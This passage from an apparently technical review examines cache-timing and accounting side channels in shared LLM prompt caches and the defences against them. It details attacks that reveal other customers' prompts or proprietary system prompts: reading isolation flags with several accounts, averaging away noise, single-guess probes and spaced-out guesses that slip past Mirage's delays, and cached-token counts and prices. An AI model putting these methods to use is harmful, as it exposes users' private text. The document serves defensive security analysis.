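These percentages apply to an attacker who has to guess unknown words. An attacker checking whether a particular person used a service already has the name to test and needs only the first correct guess. Sun and Xiao ran CacheSolidarity's code with isolation always on and detected the first hit on another customer's text with an advantage of 0.979 to 0.983. The attack fails if two other customers have already caused a flag at the end of the template, which is likely in a busy application but not in a new or rarely used one.

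Pennas and colleagues say their guarantee holds whether the attacker uses one account or several. Switching to a new account does not give the attacker another first try, because the flag is attached to the block and applies to everyone except the owner of the content that follows it.

An attacker with several accounts can exploit the flags that CacheSolidarity sets. Suppose the first account caches a long text that begins with the passage the attacker wants to test. If the victim sends that passage and then continues differently, CacheSolidarity flags the point where the two prompts diverge. When the second account sends the long text, it can reuse the cache only up to the flag. If the victim had sent nothing, it could have reused the whole text. The length of the cache hit shows the attacker whether the victim sent the passage.

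Sun and Xiao achieve an advantage of 0.973 to 0.981 in reading flags left by a victim. This is consistent with the proof, which compares caches that have the same flags and differ only in other users' text. The proof therefore leaves out information an attacker can obtain.

Sun and Xiao also found a bug in the public code. When the server reuses a block's memory for new text, the old flag remains and can prevent unrelated cache hits. They fixed it with a one-line change before taking these measurements, and anyone adopting the code should check for it.

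### Salting from the first private block

The third approach fixes the boundary in advance. Addagada proposes it as part of KVGov, a set of defences for shared caches. A root salt also splits up the common preamble that all customers send. KVGov's boundary salting leaves the preamble unsalted and adds the customer's salt s at block k, where private text begins:

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens of block j) for every block except k

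hₖ = H(s, hₖ₋₁, tokens of block k)

As with a root salt, later blocks inherit the salt, so customers can share the blocks before k but nothing from k onwards.

Addagada's example is a prompt with a 2,000-token preamble and a 119-token private tail. In blocks of 16 tokens, the whole prompt takes 133 blocks, of which the preamble fills 125. With the preamble cached, the server has to compute only the remaining 8. Addagada estimates the TTFT from the A100 measurements for a 2,119-token prefix (149.6 ms uncached, 32.8 ms cached):

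32.8 + 149.6 × 119/2,119 ≈ 41.2 ms

Boundary salting saves 108.4 ms, which is 92.8% of the 116.8 ms that full sharing would save. If the preamble has only 1,500 tokens and the total length stays the same, that share falls to 62.6%.

These are estimates, and nobody has measured boundary salting in a deployment. The formula also slightly overestimates the time. With no preamble cached, it gives 182.4 ms, longer than the measured time without a cache. Interpolating between the two measurements instead gives about 94% and 71% of the benefit.

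vLLM's `cache_salt` cannot do this, because it always applies to the first block. Boundary salting would need an extra setting for the block at which the salt begins. For now, a developer can get a similar effect by putting a secret user identifier after the system prompt, as NVIDIA suggests.

Chu and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which customers shared only a fixed system prompt. With a system prompt of about 8,192 tokens, responses were slightly faster than with SafeKV. For an application with one long preamble, a fixed boundary may therefore work as well as a classifier and is much simpler to run.

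### When the preamble is a secret

Addagada argues that leaving the preamble unsalted gives attackers nothing useful, because a block that every customer shares cannot distinguish one customer from another. However, an attacker can still test guesses about the preamble's wording, and a cache hit on a template that only some companies use shows that one of them has been active.

Addagada acknowledges in the same paper that shared preambles "routinely encode proprietary policy" and that recovering one amounts to prompt theft. In a code assistant, for example, the shared prefix may be a company's confidential source code. If the preamble is secret from other customers, the salt has to start at the first block, which removes the saving from sharing cached blocks between customers.

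A provider could combine the two methods by using a root salt for each company and adding a salt for each user at the boundary. This would stop outsiders from probing the company's system prompt, but the company's own users could still probe it. To hide the prompt from them too, the company needs a separate cache for each user.

Someone also has to choose where the shared prefix ends. If it ends too late, private text inside it can leak to other customers, and if it ends too early, customers recompute text they could have shared. Addagada suggests ending it before the first block in which a scan finds personal data, or at a point set by company policy. A scan can make the same mistakes as SafeKV's classifier. A policy is more predictable when the application builds its prompts from a fixed template, because the developer knows exactly where the user's text begins.

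## Minimum prefix lengths, noise and delayed responses

Providers can also keep one cache for all customers and make its hits harder to notice or exploit by refusing to cache short prefixes, matching text in larger blocks, or altering response times. The protection this gives depends partly on the size of the original timing gap.

### What makes a cache hit visible

Longer matches are easier to detect. Gu and colleagues varied the length of their prompts at Fireworks, Perplexity and Replicate, which all shared caches among customers in 2024. Above about 1,000 tokens, the timings separated hits from misses consistently well. As the prompts got shorter, accuracy fell to chance. The same happened when the prompts stayed at 1,000 tokens and only the matching part got shorter.

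On their own servers, Pennas and colleagues also measured the effects of model size, load and hardware:

- With a model of 0.5 billion parameters, hits and misses took about the same time, because the server could recompute a prefix very quickly. Models with 7 and 70 billion parameters showed clear gaps, and the larger one showed them at shorter lengths.
- With a 13-billion-parameter model, the gap shrank as requests arrived faster, because queueing delays outweighed the time that a hit saved.
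- A 7-billion-parameter model had a smaller gap on an H100 GPU than on the older A100, because the H100 computed the misses faster.

Slow hardware increases the time saved by a cache hit. On an Apple M4 chip, Addagada measured a TTFT of 1,861 ms without the cache and 173 ms with it, for a 3-billion-parameter model and a 781-token prefix. On the A100, caching saved 116.8 ms on a prefix almost three times as long.

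Gu and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and how easily they could detect caching at Fireworks. A provider may run its larger models on more or faster GPUs, which would offset their extra computation, so a customer can't judge the risk from model size alone. A provider also can't rely on heavy traffic to hide cache hits, because Sun and Xiao could still detect them by timing other requests in the queue.

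### Minimum lengths and larger blocks

Anthropic and OpenAI do not cache prompts below a minimum length, which depends on the model:

| Minimum prompt length | Examples |
|---|---|
| 512 tokens | Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 |
| 1,024 tokens | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and later; Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 |
| 2,048 tokens | Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 |
| 4,096 tokens | Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 |

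Neither company's documentation presents these minimums as a privacy measure. Both companies suggest lengthening some prompts to reach them. OpenAI calculates that expanding a prefix from 221 tokens to 1,024 saves money when the prefix is used in ten requests. Anthropic gives similar advice for prompts that fall just short of the minimum.

A minimum prefix length mostly removes cache hits that were already hard to detect. OpenAI's threshold of 1,024 tokens is close to the length at which the timing signal in Gu and colleagues' tests became reliable, so the prefixes it still caches are the ones that leak most clearly.

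A minimum prefix length helps when a secret comes early in the prompt and unknown text follows it. Suppose a customer's name appears at token 50, followed by 100 tokens of fixed instructions and then a long question. If the cache works in blocks of 16 tokens with no higher minimum, an attacker who knows the instructions can test guesses at the name. With a minimum of 1,024 tokens, the attacker must also guess the part of the question that falls within the first 1,024 tokens. If 2,000 tokens of known text come before the name, the minimum makes no difference.

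Larger blocks work in a similar way. Doubling the block from 16 tokens to 32 raises the number of possibilities for free text from roughly 10⁸³ to 10¹⁶⁶. Version 0.26.0 of vLLM no longer allows one-token blocks, which had made token-by-token reconstruction possible. But larger blocks do not stop an attacker from confirming one value in a known template with a single request.

Larger blocks allow less reuse, because when two prompts diverge partway through a block, the server has to recompute the matching tokens in that block. It recomputes at most 15 matching tokens per request with 16-token blocks, but could recompute up to 1,023 with 1,024-token blocks.

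Current rules about where a cached prefix ends may offer more protection than the minimum length. On Anthropic's models and on GPT-5.6 and later, a cached prefix ends at a breakpoint, often the end of a message. A later request can reuse the prefix only if it matches everything up to that breakpoint. If a customer's name and an unknown question are in the same message, an attacker who correctly guesses only the name still gets a cache miss. This protection fails if the developer places a breakpoint directly after the name, or if the attacker knows the rest of the message.

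### Why random noise is a weak defence

A provider could add a random delay to every response, but an attacker can average it out. If the delays have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent measurements has a standard deviation of σ/√n. With σ = 20 ms, averaging 100 measurements reduces the standard deviation to 2 ms, which is low enough to reveal a cache hit that saves 10 ms.

Noise makes an attack slower and harder because the attacker has to repeat the measurement. Before each repetition, the attacker must wait for the previous probe's entry to expire, or push it out with unrelated requests, without losing the victim's entry as well. In a controlled test on an undefended server, where this problem did not arise, Yan and Zhang could tell hits from misses with an AUC of 0.81 after 10 measurements and 0.96 after 20.

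For a long prefix, the attacker may not need to repeat the measurement, because the 116.8 ms saving that Addagada measured is almost six times the standard deviation in the example.

Addagada also simulated noise with a standard deviation of 20 ms, in a model where hits took 5 ms and misses took 50 ms. One attack's success rate fell from 100% to below 1%, while another's stayed at 100%. In the second attack, the simulated attacker could see directly whether text was in the cache, so the result does not show that timing attacks survive noise.

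### Delaying every hit

With full padding, the provider delays each cache hit until a miss would have finished. In Addagada's example, the server could answer in 33 ms, but the customer would wait about 150 ms. Gu and colleagues point out that customers lose the benefit of caching, while the provider still saves GPU time. Pennas and colleagues object that this slows every legitimate customer and leaves the shared cache in place, so an attacker may be able to amplify any small difference that remains.

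Padding can also hide information about a model's architecture, which per-user caches cannot do. Prefix reuse works only in decoder-only models, where no token depends on the ones after it. In an encoder, every token depends on all the others, so changing the end of a prompt means the cached results for its beginning can't be reused. Faster responses to prompts with the same beginning but different endings therefore show that a model is not an encoder.

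A customer can run this test with a single account, so separating customers' caches does not help. Gu and colleagues used it to find evidence that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small is decoder-only, which OpenAI had not disclosed. They confirmed that the embedding changed when the prompt's ending changed, so the server was not returning a stored result. The leak matters mainly for embedding models, because virtually all chat models are decoder-only.

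Padding response times might not have been enough to hide this information about the model's architecture. When Gu and colleagues sent the same prompt repeatedly, most of the fast responses contained embeddings that differed slightly from the normal ones, by around 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ in each coordinate, possibly because the cache stored numbers at lower precision. OpenAI would have had to remove these differences as well as the timing gap, or turn caching off, which the researchers consider the strongest protection for architecture information.

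### How Mirage delays suspected attacks

Mirage, the defence that Yan and Zhang propose, tries to delay responses only when someone appears to be probing. An attacker who wants to recover unknown text has to try many continuations of the same prefix. Mirage keeps a score for each sensitive prefix and raises it whenever a request continues that prefix in a new way:

new score = 0.995ᵗ × old score + 1

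Here t is the number of seconds since the last request. An exact repeat adds nothing to the score. With the default settings, Mirage starts delaying responses when the score exceeds 1, so it answers the first new continuation without added delay and delays its response to a second one sent soon afterwards. A score of 2 takes about 138 seconds to fall back to 1.

The provider chooses which prefixes count as sensitive. It can use a text filter or, more safely, treat everything as sensitive unless it knows the text is public. Mirage never delays requests under public prefixes.

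To choose the delay, Mirage fits a straight line to recent cache misses, which gives the expected time for a prompt of L tokens. It then adds an allowance q, set so that about 97% of recent misses were faster, and a 20% margin:

target = 1.2 × (a + bL + q) + a random 0 to 10 ms

If a response is ready before the target time, Mirage holds it until then. It uses the same target for hits and misses, so most of them arrive equally late. It also delays every later token by the same amount as the first. If it delayed only the first token, the tokens generated during the wait would arrive in a burst, which would show an attacker that the response had been ready earlier.

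Aiming for the slow end of the range makes cache hits harder to detect but adds more delay. When Mirage instead drew its targets at random from all recent misses, the average delay fell from 35 ms to 10 ms, but hits became easier to detect (the AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.67).

Some attackers send several guesses together and watch which answer comes back first. Mirage counters this by releasing the batch's delayed responses in random order.

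Yan and Zhang tested Mirage on 500 consultation prompts that they assembled from public names and medical questions. They ran three models on Nvidia A40 GPUs. To favour the attacker, they had the server handle one request at a time and match single tokens. The table shows how often three published attacks succeeded without a defence and with Mirage.

| Attack | DeepSeek, 14 billion parameters | Llama 3, 8 billion | Qwen1.5, 1.8 billion |
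|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 92.4% → 0.2% | 33.4% → 0% | 6.2% → 0% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 59.4% → 0.4% | 34.2% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 68.8% → 0% | 81.8% → 0% | 67.6% → 0% |

Separate caches were about as effective, with attack success rates of 0% to 1%, but they slowed responses more. On public prompts, Mirage raised the median TTFT from 54.4 to 55.2 ms in one trial, while separate caches raised the 14-billion-parameter model's median by 44% to 46%.

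For sensitive text, the advantage depends on how busy the server is. The next table gives the TTFT in milliseconds when 64 customers shared one sensitive prefix on the Llama model. All of them counted towards one score, so Mirage delayed legitimate requests.

| Defence | 8 requests per second | 16 requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 542 |
| Mirage | 91 | 611 |
| SafeKV | 88 | 1,777 |
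| Separate caches | 88 | 1,858 |

At the lower rate, Mirage was slightly slower than isolation. At the higher rate, isolation overloaded the GPU by making it compute the same prefix for every customer, and Mirage responded in a third of the time.

On the Llama model, a classifier that used only the gaps between tokens distinguished cache hits from misses with an AUC of 0.90 without a defence and 0.53 with Mirage. Mirage's delay cannot itself explain this drop, because shifting the whole stream leaves those gaps unchanged. A provider considering Mirage should repeat this test.

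### A single guess escapes the delay

By default, Mirage does not delay the first new continuation of a sensitive prefix. Yan and Zhang accept this because a single guess is unlikely to find an unknown secret. They bound the attacker's success by the chance of guessing the secret without timing information.

Despite that bound, the default version of Mirage offers no protection against an attacker who already has a name and wants to know whether it is in the cache. The attacker can tell from a single undelayed response.

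The attacker may also be able to check the same name again later, because exact repeats do not raise the score. In Yan and Zhang's realistic test, repeating a guess revealed nothing (an AUC of 0.50) because the attacker's first request had already cached the guess. When they artificially removed that effect and kept the victim's text in the cache, the AUC rose to 0.975. An attacker could get closer to those conditions by waiting for the first guess to expire, then checking whether the victim has sent the text since.

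A provider can close this gap by delaying every sensitive request, including the first. On the Llama model, this raised the TTFT of a legitimate first visit from 150 to 417 ms. The provider keeps the GPU savings, but customers get no speedup on sensitive text.

Deciding whose requests to count together is another problem. If Mirage keeps a separate score for each signed-in account, as Yan and Zhang recommend, an attacker with ten accounts gets ten undelayed guesses. They pool anonymous users under one score, but that does not stop an attacker with several verified accounts. If all customers share one score, ordinary use can look like an attack. In a stress test with a single shared score, Mirage delayed 93% of legitimate requests, with a TTFT of 87 ms instead of 25 ms.

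Even with separate scores, a doctor who asks two different questions about the same patient record within a few minutes would trigger the delay. Someone continuing a chat would also trigger it if the sensitive prefix stays the same and each new message changes the text after it. Yan and Zhang report no delays for legitimate users with separate scores, but that result comes from a simulation.

An attacker could also spread different guesses over a long period, so that the score fades between them. In an idealised test of this method, the attacker recovered the secret 76.5% of the time. The test assumed that the score returned to zero before every guess, that the victim's text stayed in the cache throughout, and that the attacker's own guesses did not interfere. Yan and Zhang consider this unrealistic because busy servers would discard the victim's text before the attacker finished guessing.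 Their argument is weaker for services that keep cached prompts for hours.

### Token counts and prices can reveal a hit

Hiding the time saved by a cache hit is not enough if the API reports the hit in another way. In 2024, DeepSeek's response times did not reveal cache hits, but the token counts in its responses did. Gu and colleagues also used these counts to confirm DeepSeek's statement that each user had a separate cache, so customers could not use them to probe one another. With a shared cache, the same counts would have exposed other users' prompts.

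OpenAI and Anthropic both report the number of cached tokens. On GPT-5.6 and later, OpenAI gives the exact length of the matched prefix, excluding its own hidden instructions. On earlier models, it rounds the number down to a multiple of 128. Rounding makes it harder to find where two prompts diverge, but a long match still shows up as a hit. Unlike response times, these counts contain no network noise, so an attacker does not need to average repeated measurements.

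Even if the counts were removed, a customer who can see the charge for a single request could tell a cache write from a cache read. On Claude Fable 5.2, writing a 2,000-token prefix to the cache for five minutes costs 2 cents, and reading it back costs 0.04 cents. Anthropic also does not count cache hits towards a customer's rate limit, so the remaining allowance could also reveal a hit. OpenAI counts cached tokens towards its tokens-per-minute limit, which avoids the rate-limit leak.

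Mirage does not address cached-token counts, so a provider that relies on delays would also need to charge and report each request as if the customer had a separate cache. Customers could then get discounts for reusing their own prompts, but would pay full price for text that only someone else had cached. The provider would keep the savings from sharing the computation. OpenAI's separate cache accounting for each `prompt_cache_key` could work this way.
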